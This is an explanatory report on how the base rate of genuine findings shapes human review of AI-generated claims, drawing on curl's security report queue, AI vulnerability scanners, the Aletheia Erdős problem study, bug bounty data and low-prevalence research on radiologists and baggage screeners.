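# How the base rate of genuine findings affects human review of AI-generated claims

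## What is a base rate, and how does it change what a reviewer's verdict is worth?

A base rate is the share of examined items that are of a given kind. If one in a hundred people who attend a screening clinic has a disease, the base rate of that disease is 1%. Doctors call this prevalence. Base rates matter wherever someone has to pick a few true cases out of many false ones. People now have to do this with the output of AI systems, which report software flaws, propose proofs and describe weaknesses in other AI systems, often faster than people can read the results. In this report, a claim is an assertion of this kind that is submitted for someone to check.

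Early on 5 November 2026, the maintainers of curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, received one automated email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. It came from a service that the AI company Anthropic runs to scan open-source code. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, reported the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the flaw it warned of. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that each issue takes hours to days to review, with better reports taking longer.

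A genuine finding is a claim that is true and meets the reviewer's standard, so the base rate depends on that standard. If the standard is "a security vulnerability", the base rate in curl's queue was 5 in 45, or 11%. If it is "a real defect of some kind", the base rate was 41 in 45, or 91%. The project had also begun to demand more of the lowest severity class, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Filtering claims before review also changes the base rate. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which thousands of raw AI findings became 99 checked reports for six projects. A maintainer reviewing the raw findings would have been looking for much the same flaws at a very different base rate.

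### The four outcomes of a verdict

A reviewer who must answer yes or no can make two kinds of error, rejecting a genuine claim or accepting a false one. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive, 100 of them genuine, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the genuine claims and 10% of the false ones.

| | Genuine claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 90 (correct acceptances) | 90 (false acceptances) | 180 |
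| Reviewer rejects | 10 (misses) | 810 (correct rejections) | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Two of the measures are calculated from the table's columns. The miss rate is the share of genuine findings that the reviewer rejects or overlooks, 10 in 100. The false acceptance rate, which psychologists call the false alarm rate, is the share of false claims that she accepts, 90 in 900. Both are 10%. Precision is calculated from the top row and is the share of accepted claims that are genuine, 90 in 180, or 50%. The reviewer therefore judges 90% of genuine claims and 90% of false claims correctly, but half of the claims she accepts are false.

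The columns are easy to fill in for an invented example, but with real claims somebody has to find out the truth first, and often nobody has. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sorted maintainers' responses to 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects into valid, invalid and uncertain. Among reports in which AI played a part, 43% were uncertain in 2024 and 52% in the first nine months of 2026. The way undecided cases are counted changes the result a good deal. Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs themselves, and maintainers accepted 37, which is 70% of all the reports but 95% of those with a definite verdict.

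A worse problem, which no choice of denominator fixes, is that this kind of data treats the maintainer's verdict as the truth. A genuine finding that a maintainer wrongly rejects therefore counts as a false claim. The data cannot show a miss rate, because measuring one requires some independent knowledge of which claims were genuine.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

The table generalises easily. Write b for the base rate, h for the share of genuine claims that the reviewer accepts (one minus the miss rate) and f for the false acceptance rate. Out of all claims, a fraction b × h are genuine and accepted, and a fraction (1 − b) × f are false and accepted. Precision is the first of these divided by the sum of both:

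precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the theorem for working out how probable something is (the claim is genuine) given an observation (the reviewer said yes). *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the same expression for medical tests, where h is called sensitivity and f is one minus specificity. The word "sensitivity" can confuse anyone who reads both the medical and psychological literature, because psychologists use it for the ability to tell targets from non-targets, as Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

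With h at 90% and f at 10%, the same reviewer produces these results from 1,000 claims:

| Base rate | Genuine claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Genuine claims missed | Share of rejected claims that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 10 | 98.8% | 90 | 50% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 50 | 10% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8.3% | 1 | 0.1% |

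Linn, Tzafrir and Gueron (2020), in *The Sky Has Its Limits in COVID-19 Testing*, worked through the 1% case with 1,000 airline travellers in place of claims. A test with these error rates finds nine of the ten infected travellers and also flags 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Those 99 are 10% of the healthy travellers but 91.7% of the positive results. People casually call both figures the "false positive rate", and much confusion comes from quoting the first when the question was about the second. A negative result is more reliable than before, since 99.9% of the travellers whom the test cleared were healthy.

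Trained people make this mistake too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. At a base rate of 1%, only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer. The paper notes that physicians often answer 80% when asked for this probability.

The rule is easier to use in odds. The odds that an accepted claim is genuine equal the odds before review multiplied by the likelihood ratio, h/f, which is how many times as likely the reviewer is to accept a genuine claim as a false one. For the reviewer in the example, the ratio is 9. In the 10% queue, the odds start at 1 to 9 and become even. In the 1% queue, they start at 1 to 99 and end at 1 to 11.

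The same calculation can be run in reverse to find how selective a reviewer must be to reach a target precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) does this for tools that predict violent re-arrest among US defendants, but the bound applies to any yes-or-no classifier, including human judgement. At a base rate of 10%, a "yes" is right half the time only if the reviewer has a likelihood ratio of 9, meaning they are nine times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. At a base rate of 1%, the ratio must be 99, and reaching 90% precision takes a ratio of 891. Few reviewers of anything difficult are that selective. The precision of a single classifier can also vary widely with the base rate. In an example from *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Its precision is 95% when half the essays are AI-written and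 about 16% when one in a hundred is.

The share of claims that reviewers confirm differs from the base rate. In the 1% queue, the example reviewer accepts 108 of 1,000 claims, so an outsider who took her acceptances at face value would put the base rate at almost 11%. Curl's history allows a rough check on how strict a real team is. According to Liu and colleagues, the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen below 5% by January 2026 and was back at around 16% by April. A team that accepted 10% of false claims should confirm about 10% of a queue even if every claim in it were false. Since curl's share fell below 5%, its maintainers must have been accepting well under 10% of false claims at that point.

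### When the queue changes and when the reviewer changes

The results in the second table's four rows differ only because the mix of claims does. The reviewer behaves identically in each row, with a miss rate of 10%. If a project receives 100 genuine claims and 100 false ones, she accepts 90 of the genuine claims and 10 of the false ones, so her precision is 90%. If 9,800 more false claims then arrive and her accuracy stays the same, she still accepts 90 genuine claims, but she also accepts 990 false ones, and her precision falls to 8%. The project wastes more time on reading and needless repairs, but it loses no genuine finding that it would have kept before.

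The table assumes that accuracy stays fixed as the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats a test's error rates as stable for practical purposes but grants that they can drift with prevalence. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) adds that the calculation carries over only if the mix of cases stays similar in other respects, such as age or stage of disease. That condition seems doubtful for AI claims. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) observes that a well-written report used to be a sign of careful analysis, but inexperienced or hostile submitters can now generate the same polish. If the additional false claims are more plausible than the old ones, f rises and precision falls further than the table implies, whereas if they are cruder, f falls and precision falls less.

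The other possibility is that the reviewer herself changes. Signal detection theory, the psychologists' standard account of yes-or-no decisions, divides her performance into two parts. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, define them for people searching images. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the observer can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence she requires before saying yes, and a conservative criterion requires more. In the simplest version the evidence for genuine and for false claims follows two bell curves of equal width, and both quantities come straight from the acceptance rates:

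d′ = z(h) − z(f)  and  c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Acceptance rates of 90% and 10% give a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0, which means the reviewer has no bias toward accepting or rejecting claims.

If this reviewer becomes stricter on the 1% queue, with c at about 1.3 and d′ as before, she accepts roughly 49% of genuine claims and 0.5% of false ones. That means she accepts about five of the ten genuine findings and about five of the 990 false claims. Anyone who tracked only the quality of accepted claims would welcome the rise in her precision from 8% to 50%. But her miss rate also rises from 10% to 51%, and the missed findings are among some 990 rejected claims that nobody has a reason to reopen.

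A low base rate lowers the precision of a reviewer's verdicts by arithmetic alone, without changing the miss rate. If rarity also makes reviewers less willing to call a finding genuine, they will miss more genuine findings, though their precision can look better. Evidence of the arithmetic effect doesn't show that this change in behaviour occurs. That takes experiments, and there are many. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that observers become less willing to report a target when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), with no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. However, those observers were searching images and displays, so the result may not carry over to bug reports.

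### Rare truths and rare errors

"Rare target" has two meanings in work on human review. It can be a valid claim, as it was in curl's queue, or a mistake, as when a programmer checks the output of a dependable coding assistant and nearly everything else should be accepted. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the second meaning when it describes intervening on erroneous outputs while trusting AI that functions well.

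The difference determines where the missed item ends up. A genuine claim that a reviewer misses goes into the rejected pile, so the natural safeguard is to reopen a sample of rejections or let submitters appeal. An error that a reviewer misses is accepted and put into use, so the sample has to come from accepted work. Rechecking the wrong pile would find very little. The 90% row of the table shows the second setting, where an acceptance is almost always right and an objection is wrong half the time.

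Triage is the first sorting of incoming reports. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* describes it as work in which analysts verify that a flaw is exploitable, assess its impact, and remove duplicates and spurious claims. A red team is a group of people or AI systems that attacks a system to find its flaws. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US standards institute NIST, adds that the testing is structured and often done together with the developers. An audit is a closer second check of a sample of items or verdicts, usually to estimate how many errors remain after the first check.

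Scalable oversight is the family of methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not check unaided. Its definitions differ somewhat. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two: Amodei and colleagues in 2016 described making effective use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues in 2022 described supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a definition closer to Bowman's, in which less capable systems oversee more capable ones. A reviewer with 1,000 claims to check, any one of which she could settle in an afternoon, has the problem Amodei and colleagues described, not the one Bowman and colleagues described. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known literature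 on that problem of scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

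## How often are claims submitted by AI systems genuine?

Published figures for the share of AI claims that are genuine run from about 2% to 94%. Much of that spread comes from differences in who filtered the claims beforehand, who judged them and what standard a claim had to meet to count. The curl project has the most useful record of how the share changes over time, because one small team has judged its security reports throughout.

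### Curl's security queue

In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, paying outsiders who reported security flaws. Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that by July 2025 it had paid a little over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities. About 5% of the reports submitted so far that year had proved genuine, down from roughly 15% in 2024. Another 20% or so were what he called AI slop, text that a chatbot had plainly produced and nobody had checked.

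By those two figures, about three-quarters of the reports were neither genuine nor recognisably written by AI, though Stenberg suspected AI behind many of these too. The 5% is therefore the base rate for all reports curl received, and the rate was lower still among those that openly involved AI. In May 2025, Willison (2025) reposted the project's complaint that it had yet to see "a single valid security report done with AI help".

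Reports were arriving at about two a week, with eight in the week before Stenberg wrote. Three or four of the security team's seven members looked at each report, and each spent 30 minutes to three hours on it. A report took 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total, and the team spent most of that time establishing that there was nothing to fix. Some members have only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all the time a volunteer had for the project that week.

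*[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, an issue of Stenberg's weekly newsletter, describes seven reports that arrived within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but none was a vulnerability, and the team took a good while to work through them. Twenty reports had arrived that year by January 16. *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (Axios, 2026) reports Stenberg's estimate that fewer than 5% of submissions in 2025 were legitimate.

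Curl ended its bounty on 1 February. Reports became less frequent at first, although *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* records that some slop had already reached the new inbox. In March the project returned to HackerOne, a platform that passes security reports from researchers to organisations, but without offering rewards. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities in April at 15% to 16%, slightly above the 2024 level. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and almost all involved AI.

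Two changes could explain why the share recovered. Curl had stopped paying for reports, which removed one reason to submit careless ones, and better models came out at about the same time. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates a doubling of report volume across the industry to the release of more advanced models and tools in February. Curl's own figures cannot separate the effects of the two changes. In Stenberg's informal poll of other maintainers, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. This gives some support to better models as a cause, since it is unlikely that all of those projects had just cancelled a bounty.

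### More genuine findings and more false claims

Between 2025 and April 2026, the share of curl's reports that were genuine tripled, but the number of false reports rose too. For every 100 reports curl received in 2025, about 5 were genuine vulnerabilities and 95 were not. In the same length of time in April 2026, it would have received 200 reports, of which about 30 were genuine and 170 were not. The team was finding six times as many vulnerabilities and rejecting almost 80% more claims.

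Many of those rejected claims still described bugs that needed fixing, even though they posed no security risk. *curl on OSS-Scanner* puts the average share of 2026 reports that turned out to be "just a bug" at about 43%, which would be 86 of the 200.

A confirmed vulnerability takes more work than a false claim, which a reviewer can close as soon as she is sure it is false. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), the team has to write a patch for a confirmed vulnerability, find out when the flaw entered the code, prepare a detailed public advisory and keep the person who reported it informed.

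By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate and close to the pace of January, when twenty arrived in sixteen days. The base rate was several times higher in May than in January, but Stenberg said the team had never experienced such pressure. He was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had begun to worry about it. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, which Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, called possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

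By November 2026, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the project's bug bounty had brought in between 2019 and July 2025. Reports had not slowed, and in late October curl began handling minor flaws in public so that outsiders could share the work.

### Scans of curl by AI tools

Curl's maintainers have also judged several batches of claims, each from one known tool or team that scanned the code. Having a single source makes these batches easier to interpret than the general queue.

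The largest came from ZeroPath and Aisle, two makers of AI security tools. *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* reports that the maintainers had worked through all 809 potential issues on the list and confirmed and fixed about 15%, or some 120. In May 2026 someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model ran it on curl and sent in five findings labelled as confirmed vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, Stenberg and his colleagues agreed that one was a vulnerability. In June a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and produced 22 issues, according to *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner submitted its 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November.

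| Claims judged by curl's maintainers | Number | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Confirmed as a real problem of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and Aisle, October 2025 | 809 | no separate count | about 15% |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 | 1 (5%) | all but "a few" |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 41 (91%) |
| General queue, 2026 | hundreds | about 15% | about 58% |

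The last row adds the April share of vulnerabilities to the 43% of reports that were ordinary bugs, so it is approximate.

The 15% for the 809 issues is the share that described any problem worth fixing, whereas the 15% for the general queue includes only security vulnerabilities. The share describing any problem worth fixing rose from 15% in the 2025 batch to 91% in the OSS-Scanner batch. Some of that improvement may come from filtering, since a list of "potential issues" is probably closer to raw output than a set of claims that a company has chosen to send.

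Which source looks better also depends on whether one counts vulnerabilities or all real defects, because OSS-Scanner's claims were less likely than an ordinary report to be vulnerabilities but far more likely to be real defects. *curl on OSS-Scanner* calls the reports high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The scanner had rated one finding as medium severity and 44 as low, and the maintainers reduced the medium one to low. No user had ever run into most of the ordinary bugs. Some of the proposed patches were nearly right, but more often a maintainer had to read an overlong report and write the fix from scratch. Eleven of the problems were still pending when Stenberg published his account, and he wondered whether taking part was worthwhile if the findings stayed so trivial.

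A base rate gives every genuine finding the same weight, so a serious flaw that OSS-Scanner found in curl counts no more than one of the five minor vulnerabilities in the November batch. An Anthropic employee found the flaw with the scanner in September 2026, before curl enrolled in the service. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Curl's team confirmed it within hours, rated it high in severity and brought forward its next release by two weeks. The project had not published a flaw of that severity since October 2023.

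The condition of the code also affects these figures. Stenberg notes that the first AI tools led to more fixes than Mythos did, partly because the easy bugs were still there to find. If every scan removes some flaws, a later and better tool may have a lower share of genuine claims on the same project, so comparing batches is a poor way to rank models.

### From 700 Erdős problems to 13 answers

Proofs raise a further difficulty, because a correct proof may answer the wrong question or repeat an old result. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many AI solutions survived each stage of checking, from the first output to the last expert opinion. Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of the hundreds of unsolved conjectures left by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. In early December 2025, a team led from Google DeepMind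 ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the database then listed as open.

The pre-screen used Aletheia's verifier, which checks proposed solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and 212 responses passed. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant field, then graded these to narrow them down quickly, even if their judgements might be noisier as a result. They left 27 candidates. The team's own specialists examined those carefully, asking outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new, and accepted 13.

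| Stage | Who decided | Candidates left | Final 13 as a share of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | | 700 | 1.9% |
| AI pre-screen | Aletheia's verifier | 212 | 6.1% |
| First grading | mathematicians, mostly non-specialists | 27 | 48% |
| Expert evaluation | specialists, with outside advice | 13 | 100% |

The specialists therefore worked at a base rate of about one in two, while the initial graders worked at about one in sixteen, even though both groups reviewed output from the same model on the same problems. The statement that "6% of the AI's solutions were genuine" applies only to the initial graders' queue.

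Twelve of the 212 responses were too ambiguous to mark, often because the question was open-ended, which leaves 200 with a definite grade. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Fifty of the correct ones answered a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, and often a trivial one. The thirteen that remained still differed a good deal in value:

| Standard | Solutions that meet it | Share of 200 |
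|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Also answers the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |
| Also appears to be new | 5 | 2.5% |
| Also settles the whole problem | 2 | 1% |
| Also merits a research paper by itself | 0 | 0% |

Of the eight correct answers that were not new, five pointed to solutions already in print and three were rediscoveries of results that the team later found in the literature. One problem had already been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. The count of new results fell from nine to five as the team searched further and consulted more people. Feng and colleagues regard five as an upper limit, because an older solution could still turn up.

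This last stage took the most effort. Deciding whether a proof was valid was easier than deciding whether somebody had already published it and whether it answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Software that checks proofs mechanically would not have helped with either of the harder tasks. In one case, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem as the database stated it, and the database had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's own wording was faulty, so the claim failed even though the proof was valid.

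None of these figures gives a miss rate. The human graders saw only responses that the verifier had passed, so they would have missed any good solution among the other 488. The first graders worked fast and outside their fields, so they may have discarded good solutions too. Both choices were sensible, since the team did not have enough experts to read 700 proofs. But the thirteen are only the genuine findings that the process caught, and the total is unknown.

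Other AI systems were solving problems from the same list by January 2026. Feng and colleagues count eight that AI had by then resolved without human help in finding the argument, including their own two. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved at least four of the other six, with arguments that closely followed earlier human work. This count includes only successes, so it doesn't show how many failed attempts people had to read. The 6.5% figure comes from one agent in one week of December 2025, and AI systems have since become much stronger at mathematics, so it would be a poor estimate for a current model.

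### Judged by outside firms, then by maintainers

The highest published rates come from Anthropic, which maintains a dashboard of candidate flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). On 2 November 2026, it showed 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

Curl's maintainers confirmed only 11% of the OSS-Scanner batch, which reached them three days later. Most of the gap between 94% and 11% could be a difference in what the judges were asked. The firms decide whether a finding is a real bug and how severe it is. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and findings that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that nobody can normally reach. By a similar standard, 91% of curl's batch passes.

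The 94.2% also comes from a selected sample. The firms had examined only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic gives them critical and high-severity findings first, so the 31,590 they had not seen may have a different rate. Of the 5,087 findings that had reached maintainers by November, 3,225 had gone to them directly, without this independent check, and may contain false positives, according to the dashboard. Maintainers who receive these findings may see a base rate lower than 94.2%.

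The rate of genuine findings was 90.6% in May, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. That figure covered 1,752 findings, all rated high or critical, and Anthropic's own researchers had assessed some of them, so it does not establish that the rate rose.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) disputes the high rates. About five months after the programme began, Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, counted 202 findings marked as fixed in the public ledger and 247 marked as withdrawn or duplicate. He took this as a reason to doubt that more than 90% were real. The counts are weak evidence for that doubt. Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new entry, so a withdrawn finding may still be genuine. An unfixed finding may also be genuine,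 because repairs take time. By November maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, about 12%. That figure is better read as a minimum for useful findings than as a base rate.

His comparison of severity ratings is more informative. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. So for a reviewer looking for serious flaws, almost half of the claims labelled serious would not qualify, even if every one described a real bug.

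Duplicates create the same kind of disagreement. A second report of a flaw is as true as the first, but it gives the maintainer nothing new. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In November Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings after discovering that many duplicated others on its list. Lee observes that several researchers now run AI tools on the same open-source code, which raises the rate of duplication. Better tools could increase duplication further, since they would all tend to find the same real flaws.

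Even a single team can change its judgment of what counts as a vulnerability within hours. On 17 April, curl's maintainers confirmed a seventh vulnerability for their next release, then reclassified it as a bug, according to *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. With only six or seven confirmed vulnerabilities, one such change alters the measured base rate by about a seventh.

### Bounty platforms in 2026

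HackerOne's data cover many organisations. Its researchers counted 560 valid reports from autonomous AI agents in 2025, 49% of those agents' submissions, according to Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025). The agents did best on surface-level flaws. In April 2026, HackerOne (2026) reported that about 25% of all submissions were confirmed as exploitable. That share had held steady while submissions grew by 76% in a year, so the platform as a whole did not show curl's fall and recovery. The two percentages are not comparable, because a report can be valid without describing an exploitable flaw.

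Base rates of this size are normal for bug bounties. In the first year that Google paid for reports of flaws in its generative AI products, about one report in six led to a fix. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes this as similar to the rate across the company's wider bounty programme. Curl's rate of 15% to 16% is almost the same, and its 5% in 2025 looks like the exception.

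Some projects still seem to be in that exceptional state. In October 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) linked Google freezing its open-source bounty to a large number of poorly researched AI reports, which made real vulnerabilities harder to identify. At about the same time, Stenberg wrote on his blog that curl had received almost no invented reports since the spring. Google had been paying for reports and curl had stopped, which may explain part of the difference.

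It has become difficult to measure a separate base rate for AI claims. The WordPress security firm Wordfence asks people who report flaws whether they used AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that 16% said yes in late November 2025 and about 66% by the following spring. These figures are self-reported, but Wordfence pays the same either way, so reporters have no financial reason to lie. At curl, every report in the months before November 2026 involved AI to some extent, so the base rate for AI claims was the same as the base rate for all reports.

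HackerOne received a record number of reports in the third quarter of 2026, 2.3 times as many as a year earlier. In October it processed about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier, so its reviewing roughly kept pace with the growth. Lee writes that the ratio of useful reports to noise is improving, but gives no number.

HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* draws on 92,194 valid reports from the year to June 2026. Organisations cut the average time to resolve a report from 135 days to 62 over two years, but the number of valid reports still open rose by 131%. Somebody has already accepted these reports as genuine, so better screening of new submissions would not shorten this backlog.

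HackerOne has kept up partly by giving fewer reports to people. Its AI agents now process nearly half of all reports and close those that are clearly spam, duplicates or irrelevant. If the agents mostly remove bad reports, the analysts who handle the rest see a higher share of genuine findings than researchers submit, as the specialists did with the Erdős problems. Lee states that the agents match or beat human accuracy on these simpler verdicts, but that doesn't show how many genuine reports they close. Some of these mistakes will be found because a person reviews any automatic closure that the researcher comments on, but those that researchers accept without comment go unrecorded.

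## Do human reviewers miss more genuine items when these are rare?

Nobody knows how many genuine reports curl's maintainers or HackerOne's analysts wrongly reject. Psychologists who study visual search can count missed targets because they place the targets themselves, and they can change how often a target appears without changing the target. In most of their experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. But several studies of doctors found no increase in the share missed, and in two of them some doctors became more inclined to report an abnormality as abnormalities became rarer.

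The question came from medicine and airport security. According to Wolfe, there are three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America, while a standard laboratory search has a target in half of its displays. Older experiments on vigilance had shown that people who monitor a screen for a signal miss more signals when few arrive. But those signals were brief, so people could miss one through a lapse of attention and had no chance to look again. A radiologist can look at an image for as long as she likes, so it was not obvious that she would also miss more cancers when they are rare.

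### Tools, suitcases and a phone game

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among pictures of other objects, taking as long as they wanted over each display. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Many later experiments used simulated X-rays of luggage. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of that research, compares searches in which 2% of bags contain a target with searches in which 50% do. At 2%, people miss a larger share of the targets but raise fewer false alarms. They answer "absent" sooner and look directly at fewer objects in each image. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on a range of tasks in which making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%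 or higher.

Some of these misses could be slips of the finger by people who are used to pressing "absent". Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let observers correct their last answer and found that they then seldom missed rare targets. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also allowed corrections, but their observers still frequently missed some kinds of rare target. Slips therefore explain part of the effect in some tasks, but not all of it.

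In 2013, Wolfe and three co-authors reported a test of 125 newly trained airport screeners, who might have learned to resist the effect. As Hopkin describes in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners worked through five sets of images, with banned objects plentiful in the fourth set and scarce in the others. They detected a larger share of the objects when these were plentiful. Some of the improvement may have come from feedback, because according to Caruso and colleagues, the screeners learned whether each answer was right only in the plentiful set.

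These experiments could provide little evidence about targets that appear less than once in a hundred images, because an observer would have to view thousands of images to see a handful. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using records from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for contraband. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the data covered about 200 million trials, so an item that appeared in only one bag in 2,000 would turn up 100,000 times.

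Players searched bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. When a kind appeared in more than 1% of bags, players spotted it 92% of the time. Thirty kinds each appeared in less than 0.15% of bags, and players spotted these only 27% of the time. Detection rose with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection between kinds of item (adjusted R² of 0.92).

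The fit is striking, but the data came from a commercial game, not from an experiment that randomly assigned how often each item appeared. Some rare items may have been harder to see. Players had also had less practice with them, and someone who has seen an object only twice may not know what it looks like in an X-ray. People doing real searches might also lack practice with rare items. Mitroff and Biggs point out that architectural distortion, a sign of breast cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, so a radiologist sees it about a tenth as often as cancer.

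### A hundred planted mammograms

All of these people knew they were playing a game or taking a test. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether the effect also occurs among specialists at work by planting mammograms in the normal workload of a breast-screening service at a large academic hospital.

The researchers used 100 mammograms. Fifty showed biopsy-confirmed cancers, found either at that examination or one or two years later. In the cases found later, the original reader had called the mammogram negative, but the study's radiologist could see the lesion in retrospect. The other 50 came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. The researchers gave every case a fictitious name and record, then added the cases to the workload over nine months, slowly enough that the share of cancers rose only from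 about 0.3% to about 1%.

Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years' experience had agreed to take part. Each planted case went to one of them, and each radiologist saw about eight. They learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it, and none reported recognising one beforehand. Nine months after the last planted case, six of the fourteen read all 100 planted cases in a laboratory over about three hours. This time half of the cases they read contained cancer, and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

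| | In the clinic, about 1% cancers | In the laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion, c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the missed cancers were visible. The difference in miss rates between the clinic and the laboratory is too large to put down to chance, but with only 50 cancers, the true miss rate in the clinic could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The difference in false positives was not statistically significant.

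The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two using the formulas for d′ and c. The radiologists used a stricter criterion in the clinic, which is consistent with the laboratory experiments. But they also seem to have distinguished cancers from normal tissue slightly better in the laboratory, which a change in criterion alone would not produce. If only the criterion had changed, cutting misses to 12% would have raised false positives to about 42%, but the laboratory rate was 27%. The difference in d′ could be due to chance, given so few cases, or something other than prevalence may have helped the readers in the laboratory.

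Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions differed in much more than the number of cancers. Ideally, they would have raised prevalence to 50%, or even 10%, in a working clinic, but the radiologists would have noticed at once. Running the 1% condition in a laboratory would have meant asking them to read thousands of normal mammograms. The researchers also could not control which radiologist opened which planted case, so they had to treat the practice of fourteen as a single observer. The miss rate in the clinic was still markedly higher when they looked only at the six radiologists who did both parts and had made 41% of the clinical readings. It was also still higher when they removed any case that the same person had already read in the clinic.

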